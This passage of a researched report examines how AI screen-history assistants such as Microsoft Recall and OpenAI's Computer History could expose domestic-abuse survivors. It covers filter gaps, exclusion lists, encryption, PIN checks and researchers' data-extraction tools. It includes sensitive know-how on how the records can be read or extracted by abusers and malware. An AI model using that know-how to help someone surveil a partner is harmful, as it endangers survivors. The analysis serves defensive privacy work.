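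When ChatGPT uses a memory file to answer a question, it sends the relevant text to OpenAI as part of the conversation, which may create another copy. Kaspersky reports that OpenAI stores this text under the same rules as any other chat, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* adds that such chats may become training data, depending on the user's settings. Deleting the memory file afterwards would presumably leave the chat in place. Records of the same half hour could therefore end up in the browser history, the event log, a memory file and a conversation, each with its own deletion rules.

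### Who can use these products in December 2026

Most household computers can't run any of these assistants yet. Recall works only on Copilot+ PCs, which are recent Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, published in September 2026. The share that record anything must be lower, since Recall is off until each user of the computer opts in. Recall comes with Windows at no extra charge, and Microsoft's support page describes it as a preview.

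Microsoft seems undecided about Recall's future. In November, the German site FinanzNachrichten carried a report, *Windows 11* (2026), that the company apparently plans to offer Recall more widely after making some changes. Microsoft is also testing Project Pantheon, which saves only the content a user selects (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*).

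Chronicle was short-lived. OpenAI announced it on 20 April 2026 as an opt-in preview for Mac users with a ChatGPT Pro subscription outside the EU, the UK and Switzerland, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex*. Computer History followed on 13 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). It also runs only on Macs and is off by default. Users must first turn on Memories, the setting that lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to another. In a company workspace, an administrator must allow Computer History before employees can opt in. OpenAI added the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK a week after launch.

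Individuals need a Pro plan, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list three, at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The cheapest costs as much as the top of the usual price range for stalkerware that Liu and colleagues reported. Few abusers would pay that for a tool that works only on a Mac and that their partner can see in the settings. For now, abuse is more likely where a woman already has the subscription for her work or a couple shares one.

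The price may not protect people for long. OpenAI often gives new features to its highest-paying customers first. Its personal finance tool, for example, went to paying subscribers before reaching free users in the United States in October 2026. Computer History could also reach free users later. The number of Copilot+ PCs will also grow as people replace old laptops, even if Microsoft does nothing more to promote Recall.

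Products have left this market as well as entered it. Rewind AI, the best-known early product of this kind, changed its name to Limitless, and Meta bought it in December 2025. The Mac app then shut down and stopped capturing screens.

Some newer assistants look similar but work differently. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working on a task between conversations. A dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it doesn't work on the user's screen. Apple's new Siri app can answer questions much like the ones MacStories put to Computer History, but an assistant doesn't need a screen history for that if it can search someone's messages and files directly. ChatGPT can also read and search Apple Messages on a Mac through a plugin. A screen history adds little to what an abuser at an unlocked Mac could already find in messages still in the app. It adds more about web pages,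 messages that have disappeared, and the order in which someone did things.

### Plans for an assistant that always watches

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a much broader assistant. In an August 2026 interview with Cory Levy, the founder of the start-up programme Z Fellows, he imagined one that "watches every meeting you're in, records every call" and has the context of the user's whole life. *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, said that OpenAI could unveil such a version of ChatGPT within six months, by about February 2027. Altman thought the technology was one generation of models away from being "incredibly useful".

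Altman's example was a chief executive with more information than one person can keep track of. The assistant might watch as she types a sales email, then suggest changes based on the customer's history and past conversations. He said users would choose whether to connect their texts, email, documents and other sources, and that the assistant would carry out tasks only with their permission.

Altman made this remark in an interview, not a product announcement, and OpenAI may build something narrower or take longer. If it builds what he described, the record would cover speech as well as text and combine sources that an abuser now has to search one by one. The controls he mentioned would let users limit what the assistant can access, but a partner who has the password, or can demand it, could use the same controls to connect more sources.

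In September, OpenAI released a Mac plugin that listens to meetings and writes notes with a to-do list. It deletes the audio once the notes are ready, but the notes remain, so a person who opens them later can still find out what people said.

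## What filters and app-level blocks keep out of the record

An assistant may automatically keep passwords and card numbers out of its record and skip private browsing windows. The user can also exclude specific apps and websites, and developers can block recording of their own apps' windows. Most of these measures work better against a thief than against a controlling partner, who is looking for different information.

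### Recall's filter for sensitive information

Recall's filter is on by default, but the user can turn it off. Microsoft decides what the filter looks for. It runs on the computer itself and uses the same classification software as Purview, Microsoft's product for detecting and labelling sensitive data. If the filter detects something sensitive, Recall doesn't save the snapshot, according to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*.

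The journalist Avram Piltch has tested the filter twice. He described the first test in December 2024, in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*, and the second in August 2025, for the technology news site The Register. The results of the second test below come from The BL:UF's report.

| What was on the screen | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A card number, username and password in Notepad, next to the words "Capital One Visa" | 2024 | Saved |
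| A name, date of birth and Social Security number in a PDF loan application | 2024 | Saved |
| Card details in a web form that Piltch wrote himself, with a label asking for a card number | 2024 | Saved |
| Card details on the payment pages of two online shops | 2024 | Kept out |
| Card details on Microsoft's own shopping site | 2025 | Kept out |
| A bank account's routing and account numbers | 2025 | Kept out |
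| The same bank's home page, balance and deposits | 2025 | Saved |

Piltch made up most of the data in the first test, which might have affected a filter that checks whether a card number is valid. But he also tried one of his own cards and got the same result.

The filter seems to rely partly on familiar cues. In the second test, it usually worked when words such as "password" were on the screen, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*. It still let through some card numbers, passwords and Social Security details, It's FOSS reported. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont also found the filter unreliable in his own 2025 test.

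Piltch tried only a few examples each time, so his results show what the filter can miss but not how often it does. Microsoft responded to the first test by promising further improvements. There seems to be no published test from 2026, and the current version may do better.

The results for bank pages are the most worrying for someone with a controlling partner. A husband may already know his wife's account number, or could find it on a statement. But he could learn from her balance and deposits that she is putting money aside, and from the bank's home page that she has an account he didn't know about.

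### Sensitive topics

Recall would save the shelter's web page in the earlier example even if its filter never made a mistake, because the page contains nothing that the filter looks for. Microsoft lists more than 100 types of information that Recall tries to detect. Nearly all are bank, tax and identity numbers, passwords or other credentials, including eight kinds of key and connection details for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The list includes the number that identifies a patient of Britain's National Health Service, but not symptoms, treatments, domestic-violence help or legal advice.

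Part of the reason is probably technical. A program can identify a card number by its standard format and check digit, but a page about leaving a violent husband has no standard format and may look much like a news story or novel on the same subject.

Kaspersky reports that Computer History doesn't read a password field if the characters appear as dots. That rule wouldn't cover a password in an ordinary note, the kind of text Recall's filter missed in Notepad. OpenAI described no content filter for the older Chronicle and told users to pause recording before they looked at anything sensitive.

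OpenAI comes closer to filtering by topic in its web browser, Atlas, which can keep summaries of what a person reads online. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the filters aim to leave out addresses, medical records, financial information, identity numbers and login details. Atlas also doesn't summarize certain sensitive sites, such as adult sites. *ChatGPT Atlas* doesn't mention abuse support or legal advice, and a filter for medical records might not catch a search about an injury.

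None of these companies says that its recording feature leaves out domestic-violence help or legal advice by default. The browser company Brave has a feature for abuse-support sites, but it controls the browser's own history, not a screen history. Snyder introduced the feature in 2023 in *Request “Off the Record”*. A website can ask the browser to treat a visit as off the record, and Brave also keeps a built-in list of sites that serve abuse victims and have asked to take part. The Brave engineer Sahib told other web developers that the list includes loveisrespect, a US site about abuse in dating relationships.

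When someone opens one of these sites, Brave asks whether to go off the record. If she agrees, the browser leaves the visit out of its history and puts cookies and other traces in temporary storage, which it discards when she leaves the site or closes the tab. Snyder warns that the feature can't stop the operating system from logging. The feature alone would therefore not keep the page out of Recall.

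### Private windows and exclusion lists

A private window keeps everything the user does in it out of the record, whatever the subject, but the user has to open one and the assistant has to recognise it. Recall recognises private windows in Edge, Chrome, Firefox, Opera and recent versions of other browsers based on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. If the woman in the example had read the shelter's page in a private window, neither Recall nor Computer History should have recorded it.

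Private browsing is easy to get wrong under stress. Snyder notes that people forget to open a private window before visiting a site, or forget to close it afterwards and continue ordinary browsing in it. Private browsing also covers only the browser. If she reads an email from the shelter in a separate mail program, the assistant can record it as usual.

An exclusion list applies automatically, but the user has to know in advance what to put on it. The reviewer at MacStories excluded two password managers and the Mac's own password store before he started using Computer History, and expected to add more once he saw what it collected. Kaspersky recommends adding every private messaging app and financial site by hand, then checking the record at least a couple of times a week for anything the user forgot to exclude. It advises people who live with an overly controlling family member to limit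 the feature or turn it off.

Exclusions generally apply only to what is recorded after someone adds them. Bejcek's *How can I exclude certain apps from being recorded?* states that excluding an app in Rewind, now discontinued, did not change what the program had already saved. IT Brief Australia reported that the lists in Computer History also affect only future collection. In Recall, a user who finds a snapshot of an unwanted site can delete every snapshot of that site and then add it to the list.

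Recall can filter particular websites only in Edge, Chrome, Firefox and Opera, and only when the site is in the tab the user is looking at. Microsoft lists three ways in which parts of a filtered site can still appear:

- another page may embed some of its content, such as a video in a news article;
- its name may be visible on a tab in the background;
- it may appear in the browser's history when the user opens that page.

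A list of blocked sites can also reveal what the user wanted to hide. To keep a shelter's website out of Recall this way, she has to type its address into a settings page, where it stays. With Computer History, the user can instead list the only apps and sites it may record. Vaughan (2026), in *Computer History*, recommends this to software developers as the safer choice. A list of only her work programs wouldn't include any shelters, and it would also keep sites she hadn't thought of from being recorded.

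### How Signal, Brave and AdGuard block Recall

An app's developer can protect people who have never heard of Recall or its settings. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, did this for its Windows 11 users in May 2025 by putting a digital rights management (DRM) flag on its window. Video companies use DRM to stop viewers from copying what they watch. Windows leaves a flagged window blank in any screenshot, including those Recall takes.

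jlund (2025) wrote in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, on Signal's blog, that Microsoft had "simply given us no other option". Recall already left out private browser windows, but Microsoft had given other apps no equivalent way to exclude themselves. Signal used the DRM flag instead, which blocks every screenshot program, not just Recall.

Screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly with the flag on, so a blind woman may have to choose between reading her messages on the computer and keeping them out of Recall. The flag also makes it harder for a survivor to take a screenshot of a threat as evidence.

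Signal made its block on Recall easy to turn off. The user sees a warning and has to confirm the change. This prevents accidental changes, but it wouldn't deter a partner at the keyboard who wants Recall to save the chats.

Two more companies began blocking Recall in July 2025, according to Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*. Brave could use a more precise method because it makes a browser. It tells Windows that every tab is private, so Recall skips them all while ordinary screenshots and screen readers keep working. Sahib, in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*, names intimate partner violence as a case where a lasting record of someone's browsing is especially open to abuse. The block also partly fills a gap in Brave's off-the-record feature, which kept the shelter's page out of the browser history but not out of Recall. Again, anyone who can open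 the browser's settings can turn the block off.

AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, went further and added an option that disables Recall. The option turns on automatically when the user enables AdGuard's tracking protection. The company argued that PINs are easy to crack and that filters may miss sensitive content. Disabling Recall doesn't depend on recognising a sensitive page or app, but it takes the feature away from the user as well as from a partner who has been reading it.

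### Assistants that read text

Signal's block probably wouldn't work against an assistant like Computer History. The DRM flag removes a window from pictures of the screen, whereas Computer History reads text through the Mac's accessibility framework. This is an inference from how the two systems work, as nobody seems to have published a test. Signal built its block for Windows and Computer History runs only on Macs, so the question hasn't come up directly yet.

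An app could withhold its text from the accessibility framework, but screen readers would then have nothing to read. Signal's flag causes problems for some accessibility software, whereas withholding text would cause them for every tool that depends on the framework, and blind users would be affected most. A better solution would let an app hide its text from a recording assistant but still give it to a screen reader. For that, the operating system or the assistant would have to distinguish between the two.

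Brave's block is for Windows, so it wouldn't automatically work on a Mac. There, a Brave user would have to open a real private window or add the browser to Computer History's exclusion list. Protection then depends again on the user knowing about the assistant and setting it up correctly.

### People who never agreed to the recording

All of these products ask the computer's user for permission, but not the people who write to that user. Landymore, in *Microsoft’s AI Secretly Copying All Your Private Messages*, reports that Beaumont sent someone a self-deleting message with an unpublished photo of a famous friend. Recall on Beaumont's own computer saved the message and indexed the photo under the friend's name. If the recipient had been using Recall, it could have done the same on their computer.

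Microsoft says that Recall doesn't use facial recognition but can identify people from context, such as the number on an athlete's shirt. The name in Beaumont's test may therefore have come from something else on the screen. Either way, the friend's picture came up in a search, and the friend had no say in it.

Signal's *Screen Security* explains that the setting prevents screenshots only on the user's own device, so it doesn't protect a sender's messages on the recipient's computer. Suppose a woman has left her husband and sends messages to their daughter, who reads them on a laptop at her father's house. The mother can set the messages to disappear and turn on every protection on her own computer, but whether a copy survives depends on the settings of a laptop she can't see. Beaumont advises asking before discussing anything sensitive with someone who uses a Windows PC, but the daughter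 may not know the answer.

Companies mostly leave other people's consent up to the user. Before someone turns on Computer History, a notice says that they agree to pause it during calls to avoid recording others without consent. The MacStories reviewer welcomed the reminder but doubted that many people would follow it, even though pausing takes one click. The same problem arises when ChatGPT searches existing messages. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) points out that one person can give it access to years of conversations without permission from anyone else in them.

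### When a gap arouses suspicion

Whoever is using the account sets most of the controls in this section. An abuser who can get into the settings can turn off a filter, remove a site from the exclusion list or allow recording of an app that his partner had blocked. Recall requires a face, fingerprint or PIN to change its settings, so he would first have to pass that check. If he does, his partner may keep relying on an exclusion that he has removed.

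An abusive partner can also learn from gaps in the record. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV, 2024) warns that if a browser suddenly has no cookies, an abusive person may realise that someone has been deleting them. Snyder makes a similar point about private windows, using an invented couple, Sarah and Stan. Stan suspects that Sarah is planning to leave, and signs that she has used private browsing could put her in more danger even if he never finds out what she read.

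Brave's off-the-record feature hides only the sensitive site and keeps recording the rest. In a proposal to make it a standard for all browsers, Sahib (2023) wrote that existing tools hide either too much, which invites suspicion, or too little. The proposal expired in January 2024. *Request-OTR Header*, Sahib's presentation of the idea, also mentions a "hand over your phone" check, in which someone demands to look through the device on the spot. A history full of recipes and news is more likely to satisfy that person than an empty one.

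Noticeable gaps are harder to avoid in a screen history, because the record normally covers the whole computer. In Computer History, half an hour in a private window may leave a gap between two of the ten-minute entries. AdGuard's option would leave a much larger one, since Recall would save nothing new from the day she turned the option on. Signal's block may be visible too. The picture at the top of its announcement shows a Windows desktop with a black rectangle in place of the chat window. A partner who found a snapshot like that couldn't read the messages, but he could ask her what was behind the rectangle.

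Recall shows a badge on its icon in the corner of the screen while the user is on a filtered site or has a private window open. Microsoft added the badge so that users could check that the filter was working, but anyone looking over the user's shoulder can see it too.

A gap in the record can have an innocent explanation. A woman might have closed her laptop to make dinner, or paused the recording during a work call. But if her partner saw her typing at the time, he would know that something was missing.

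## Encryption, sign-in and the partner who knows the PIN

A filter or an exclusion list can keep a page out of the record, while encryption and sign-in checks determine who can later read what is recorded. Security engineers describe these protections using the idea of a trust boundary, inside which a system assumes that people and programs may see the data. Microsoft has moved Recall's trust boundary once, and researchers still dispute whether it is in the right place. Most of the dispute is about malware, but an objection about abusive partners came up within two days of the announcement.

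### The design of May 2024

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, which were to go on sale on 18 June. Recall would be on by default, and Meyer (2024) reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature* that people who didn't go into its settings during setup would automatically authorise it to save snapshots. A Microsoft spokesperson nonetheless described this as a choice to opt in or out from the start.

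Regulators in the UK and Ireland were already asking questions when Microsoft stressed that the snapshots would stay on the computer. The company said an attacker would need physical access to the device and would have to unlock it and sign in to see them. Eva Galperin, a cybersecurity expert who has long campaigned against stalkerware, replied on X: "I've got some news for Microsoft about how domestic abuse works."

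Requiring physical access and a sign-in hinders a stranger but not a partner who shares the laptop and already knows the password, as many of the abusers described to Freed and colleagues did.

Researchers soon found that the sign-in protected less than Microsoft had implied, even against strangers. Windows encrypts the whole drive, so a thief can't read the files on a laptop that is switched off, but once someone has signed in, programs can read them. *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* describes how Beaumont got Recall to run before its release, on a computer without the AI chip it was supposed to need. Recall kept the text it extracted from the screen in an ordinary database with no encryption of its own. According to an Ars Technica article quoted by the technology news site OSnews, Beaumont found that someone signed in to any account on the computer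 could get at this database, not just the person whose screen Recall had recorded. Several days of text took up about 90 kilobytes, less than a fifth the size of one screenshot from a large display.

Beaumont also tried a widely available data-stealing program on his own test computer. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the program had already taken the Recall data, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). Alexander Hagenah, an executive at the Zürich financial infrastructure company SIX Group, released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data automatically, to show how easy this was.

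This design treated every account on the computer as trusted. A husband who shared a laptop with his wife could have read her history while signed in to his own account, even though the couple might have assumed that separate accounts kept their histories private.

Encryption could fix what Beaumont and Hagenah had found, but it could do much less about Galperin's objection or a related one from OSnews. OSnews warned that an abuser might demand that his partner leave Recall on at all times. Being able to turn it off would then be of little use to her.

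### Withdrawal and redesign

On 7 June, eleven days before the planned release, Microsoft announced three changes. Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. To view their history, users would have to register with Windows Hello, the Windows system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and confirm that they were present. Windows would encrypt the search index, and would decrypt snapshots only after that check. Six days later, the company withdrew Recall from the launch so that volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme could try it first. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) contains both announcements.

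The full redesign came on 27 September, in Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). It had four main parts.

Recall is opt-in for each account on the computer, and each user can remove it entirely. An employer's IT department can block it but can't turn it on for an employee. Likewise, someone who administers the family laptop can't start recording his partner's account without getting into it.

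Recall encrypts each snapshot with its own key, scrambling it so that only someone with that key can read it. The snapshots are therefore only as safe as their keys. The computer's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component built into the hardware, protects the keys and ties them to one user's Windows Hello identity. A program that copied the stored snapshots to another computer would get only scrambled data.

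This part also stopped users from viewing snapshots from other accounts, and Microsoft states that even an administrator can't view them. This helps some people living with an abuser, because the person who buys and sets up a laptop often becomes its administrator. It doesn't help couples who share one account, since Windows treats them as one user.

A layer of software beneath Windows sets aside part of the computer's memory, which Microsoft calls an enclave, and the rest of Windows can't read it. Recall decrypts and searches the record inside the enclave and releases only what the user asks to see.

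Recall prompts for a Windows Hello check whenever someone opens it or changes its settings. The access this grants expires after a time, and Recall limits how quickly a program can send it requests. If Recall detects tampering with its security settings, it resets them to safe defaults.

Suppose the woman in the earlier example opens Recall to find a recipe and looks at the camera. Windows recognises her and allows the enclave to use her keys. The enclave searches the index for her search phrase, decrypts the matching snapshots and passes them to the program that displays them. If she comes back an hour later, she will probably have to look at the camera again.

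David Weston, a Microsoft vice president for security, told SecurityWeek that Recall was now "tied to the user's physical presence" (*Controversial Windows Recall AI Search Tool Returns With Proof-of-Presence Encryption, Data Isolation*). He also said the company had never built anything this significant to protect data on a user's own computer. A Microsoft team spent months reviewing the design and trying to break into it, and an outside security company did its own tests. The September announcement covers malware, tampering and other people with accounts on the computer, but it doesn't discuss someone who signs in with the owner's PIN.

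Microsoft released Recall to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. The University of Pennsylvania's information security office strongly urged the university's Windows administrators to disable it that month, GeekWire (2026) reported. Beaumont tested the new version too. According to the newsletter *this week in security* (2025), he found that making Recall opt-in was an improvement, but that its security was only slightly better and it still carried significant risks.

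### When a PIN is enough

Weston's phrase about physical presence suggests that Recall always checks a face or fingerprint. In fact, it depends on what the person is doing.

| Action | What Recall requires |
|---|---|
| Starting to use Recall on an account | A face or fingerprint registered with Windows Hello; a PIN alone isn't enough |
| Opening Recall later to search or view snapshots | A Windows Hello check, with a PIN as the fallback |
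| Changing Recall's settings | A Windows Hello check, with a PIN as the fallback |
| Reading Recall after someone else has opened it | Nothing more until the permission expires |

Microsoft said in its September 2024 announcement that Recall accepts a PIN as a fallback, so that people don't lose their history if a camera or fingerprint reader breaks, but only after the user has set up Recall. According to Microsoft's current support page, users must have a face or fingerprint enabled "to launch and use Recall". This rule concerns what the user has registered. The same page describes secure Windows Hello sign-in as using either biometric data or a PIN that works only on that device.

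Microsoft may have begun enforcing the registration rule more strictly. In a mid-2026 Windows forum post, *Windows Recall requiring facial or fingerprint recognition?*, Mark K described someone whose desktop computer had neither a camera nor a fingerprint reader. This person had reportedly used Recall until it began to require one or the other. The account is second-hand, concerns one machine, and does not establish whether a PIN still works after registration.

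A PIN that works on only one device helps protect a user against strangers, because a criminal in another country who obtains it can't use it without the laptop. It offers no protection against a partner who lives with her, because the laptop is in his home. He may also have seen her type the PIN hundreds of times, since she uses it to sign in to Windows.

A woman's partner may also be able to guess her PIN. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If he knows that she always uses a day and a month, there are only 366 possibilities, and the chance rises to about 1 in 37. If he knows that she uses a relative's birthday, he might need only a few guesses. Windows slows down repeated wrong guesses, which is effective against a program that tries every number but much less effective against a partner who can guess the PIN in a few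 tries.

Requiring a face or fingerprint every time would stop a partner who has only the PIN, but some people would lose access to their history when a sensor broke. It also wouldn't help if the couple had both registered fingerprints on a shared account, or if a woman's partner could make her look at the camera.

The check still protects her in one common situation, when she leaves the laptop unlocked (to have a shower, say) and her partner doesn't know the PIN. He can immediately open her email, her browser history and most of the other things Recall copies, but Recall itself will require him to verify his identity.

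Recall can also keep its copies after she has secured the originals. If she changes her email password after he has learned it, he can no longer open her inbox, but snapshots of the emails she read before the change stay in Recall until she deletes them or Windows removes them to save space. Until then, anyone who can open Recall can read them.

### Hagenah's second finding

In April 2026, Hagenah published a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, for the redesigned version. He hadn't broken the encryption, and he called the enclave "rock solid". But he says in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* that "the trust boundary ends too early". He described a problem at the last step of the recipe search, when the decrypted snapshots leave the enclave and go to the program that displays them, which has much weaker protection. Once the user has signed in to Recall,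 another program running in the same account can get the snapshots from there.

The other program needs no administrator rights, but someone has to get it onto the computer first, and it has to wait for the user to open Recall. It can then take everything Recall has saved, not just the results of one search, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026). The same article quotes Beaumont, who tested Recall separately that March. He wrote that an ordinary program in the user's account could read the database, and no security software raised an alert during his test. He also found that the database held kinds of user activity data that Microsoft hadn't publicly described.

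Hagenah sent his findings and source code to Microsoft on 6 March. The company opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April, concluding that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall", as iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reported. Weston then thanked him publicly but denied that the report showed a bypass of a security boundary or unauthorised access to data. He added that the time limit on each sign-in and the limits on repeated requests reduced what a malicious program could do.

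Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains Microsoft's reasoning that Windows deliberately lets programs interact with each other, and that antivirus software depends on this. On this view, a program the user has run is already inside the security boundary, whether or not the user knows what it does.

Microsoft's reply is consistent with its own design documents. The September 2024 announcement calls the display program "untrusted" and explains that requested information must leave the enclave for the user to see it. A malicious program in someone's account would put more than Recall at risk, because it could also read that person's documents and watch the screen.

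But in the same announcement, Microsoft told customers that the time limit would restrict malware that tries to "ride along" when a user signs in, which is what Hagenah's tool does. Microsoft could answer that it said "restrict", not "prevent", but few customers would notice the difference. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reports that the tool's access can last long after the user has stopped using Recall. If so, the time limit is a weaker defence than Weston's statement suggests.

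The amount of material also makes this worse than an ordinary theft of files. TechSpot reported that Hagenah described Recall's record as a "comprehensive behavioral profile". According to Microsoft, the information stored with a snapshot includes the time, the window title and how long the user spent in an app. A program that gets into Recall can copy months of past activity at once, whereas one that monitors the screen captures only what happens after it starts running.

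Hagenah also found that, without a Windows Hello check, a program could obtain some recent snapshots and other details, and could delete the whole record. iTnews reports that these findings were separate from the case Microsoft closed. The company's main defence, that the user had authorised the access, doesn't obviously apply to these findings.

Hagenah told CSO Online that Microsoft could block his method fairly easily by adding protection to the display program. A lasting solution would be harder, because Recall would have to show snapshots without passing the decrypted data to an unprotected program. On the evidence so far, Hagenah has the better argument about what users were led to expect, and Microsoft is right that his method stays within the security boundary it had set.

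Neither position makes much difference to a woman whose partner knows her PIN. Even with Hagenah's lasting solution, Recall would still show him the snapshots, because both Hagenah and Microsoft treat anyone who passes the Windows Hello check as the rightful user.

Hagenah's method could matter if a woman's partner doesn't know her PIN but has put spyware on her computer. Spyware normally starts collecting on the day he installs it. If it could also read Recall, he might see what she did in the months before, as soon as she next opened her Recall history. Hagenah told CSO Online that using his method for targeted abuse or surveillance was "absolutely realistic". Few abusers could carry out the method themselves, but a stalkerware vendor could build it into a product.

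### Computer History's unencrypted files

Kaspersky suggests that OpenAI avoided constant screenshots in Computer History because it had seen how people reacted to Recall. However, OpenAI didn't add anything like Recall's protection for the saved record.

The memory files are unencrypted plain text. OpenAI warns that other programs in the same Mac account may be able to read them, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. The Mac isolates the raw events from other apps unless the user gives those apps permission. OpenAI therefore gives more protection to data it deletes within two days than to summaries that may stay on the computer for years.

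OpenAI gave the same warning about Chronicle, whose memories were also unencrypted files. It presented the format partly as a convenience, since users could read, edit or delete the files without special software. A woman could use this to check what the assistant had written about her, but anyone else who got into her account could read or change the files just as easily.

A malicious program can steal data more easily here than from Recall, because it doesn't have to wait for the user to open anything and the files are small and already in plain language. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes told Help Net Security that the files could give data-stealing malware a ready-made map of someone's workday.

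The difference also matters inside a home. If the woman in the shower had left a Mac unlocked, her partner could read the summaries with no further check. Kaspersky advises Mac users to turn off automatic login, require a password as soon as the computer wakes, and make sure drive encryption is on. Following this advice would give him less time to find the Mac unlocked, but it wouldn't stop him if he knew the password.

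Unlike the first version of Recall, Computer History has always been off by default. But anyone who gets into the account can read the record, much as they could under the Recall security design that Microsoft abandoned in 2024.

### The thief, the malware and the partner

Much of the confusion about whether these products are "secure" comes from treating different attackers as the same. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US non-profit that trains journalists in digital security, lists shared devices and infected devices as separate risks of Recall. A thief has the computer but can't sign in. Malware runs inside the account but can't pass a face scan or enter a PIN it hasn't captured. An abuser who can sign in has the computer and usually the PIN or password.

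| Protection | Thief | Malware in the user's account | Authenticated abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the whole drive | Stops a thief who takes a computer that is switched off | No effect while the user is signed in | No effect |
| Sign-in to the computer | Stops a thief who can't guess it | No effect once the user has signed in | No effect if he knows the password or finds the computer unlocked |
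| Recall's own encryption and enclave | Adds a second barrier | Protects most of the record until the user opens Recall | Stops him from another account, but not from hers |
| Windows Hello check each time Recall opens | Adds another barrier | Usually makes it wait for the user | Stops him if he has only an unlocked computer, but not if he has the PIN |
| Time limit on each Recall session | Little effect | May limit what it takes | Little effect, since he can sign in again |
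| Stronger protection for Recall's display program (proposed) | No effect | Would block Hagenah's method | No effect |

Only the protections in the first two rows apply to Computer History. They work well against a thief, but malware or a partner signed in to the same account can still read its summaries.

Recall's redesign helped most against thieves and people with other accounts on the same computer. It also made it harder for malware to get at Recall's data, though by less than Microsoft's description suggested. Whether it protects a woman from her partner depends on household details that no security test measures, such as whether they share an account and whether he has ever seen her type her PIN.

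The PIN that opens Recall is also the Windows sign-in PIN. If the woman at the shared laptop changed it, her partner could no longer open her history with the old one, but he would find out about the change the next time he tried to use the computer.

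## How a partner could obtain and use the record

A partner who knows the PIN can open Recall as if he were its owner, and on an unlocked Mac he can read Computer History without a PIN. *Intimate Partner Violence Digital Considerations* (Celi, Guerra and Knodel, 2025), a draft for engineers who design internet protocols, lists devices, the home network, the means of signing in, identity information and accounts as things an abusive partner may be able to access. Some abusers have access to one of these and some to all of them.

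With access like this, he could see his partner's screen history in five ways. He could look at a computer already unlocked, sign in with a password or PIN he knows, or insist that she keep the feature on and show him the results. He could also set up a computer before giving it to her, or look in an AI account they share.

### At the keyboard

A partner needs only a few minutes alone with the user's unlocked computer to look through the record. This works well with Computer History, because its timeline opens without another identity check. It usually fails with Recall, unless the user has just opened Recall and walked away.

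A woman whose partner looked through her history probably wouldn't notice. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI seems to offer a log of who has viewed it, and such a log would be hard to build because the computer can't identify who is at the keyboard. If he typed a question into ChatGPT, though, it would normally appear among her chats, where she might see it.

Signing in to her account requires more, since he needs both the computer and her password or PIN. Many abusers already have both, often from a time when the relationship was good. This method works with both products, and Windows or macOS would treat him as the account's owner.

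A partner may not have to be in the same building to see the record. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting sensitive data like credit cards and passwords*, people can get into Recall's record with a PIN or by remote access, meaning software that lets someone operate a computer from another one. That software would have to be set up on the victim's laptop beforehand, and the laptop would have to be on. Remote access is an exception to the claim that Recall's data never leaves the house, but it takes more preparation than most of the abusers in the study by Freed and colleagues undertook.

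People who flee often can't take everything with them, as in Refuge's account of Mina and her smartwatch. If a woman leaves a shared laptop behind, her partner has her history and unlimited time to go through it. He will be most interested in the weeks before she left, because that is when she would have looked for somewhere to live.

### When she knows he is reading it

An abuser needs no technical access to keep the feature on if his partner is too afraid to refuse when he insists. She knows about the surveillance because he has told her, and some abusers prefer that she know.

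A partner can have the user open her own history in any product that lets people view it. Recall's encryption and face check don't prevent this, because she passes the face check herself. If she pauses the recording or deletes an entry, he may see the gap and ask her about it.

The closest published account of this kind of arrangement is jessmaeve's *Chapter One*, a survivor's essay about her partner of 23 years. He required her to give friends and family a particular phone number so that he would have a recording and transcript of every call. He pasted the transcripts into ChatGPT, asked it to analyse her tone and behaviour, and compared the answers with call logs. He also built a custom model to go through her journals, poems and essays.

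She writes that he treated the model's reading of her as the truth and dismissed her explanations as excuses. If she paused, he called it evasion, and "a date mismatch became proof". He used the chatbot to rehearse his interrogations.

This is one person's account of one relationship, and her partner used call recordings, not a screen history. She also writes that AI didn't cause the abuse. But he had to combine a recording service, searchable transcripts and a chatbot to interpret them. Computer History combines similar parts in one product for the screen, so someone who wanted to do the same thing with a partner's laptop would have less to build.

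### A computer that comes with the feature on

An abuser who sets up a computer before giving it to their partner needs access to the device beforehand and a way to reach the record afterward. Having access beforehand is fairly common, since abusers often pay for their partner's devices.

Microsoft has made it difficult for a man to turn on Recall for his partner by requiring each user's own consent, but Windows can confirm only that someone using the account agreed. If he creates her account and makes the setup choices himself, Windows treats his consent as hers. Recall also requires a registered face or fingerprint, which makes it harder for him to complete the setup without her, and its icon is visible once she starts using the computer.

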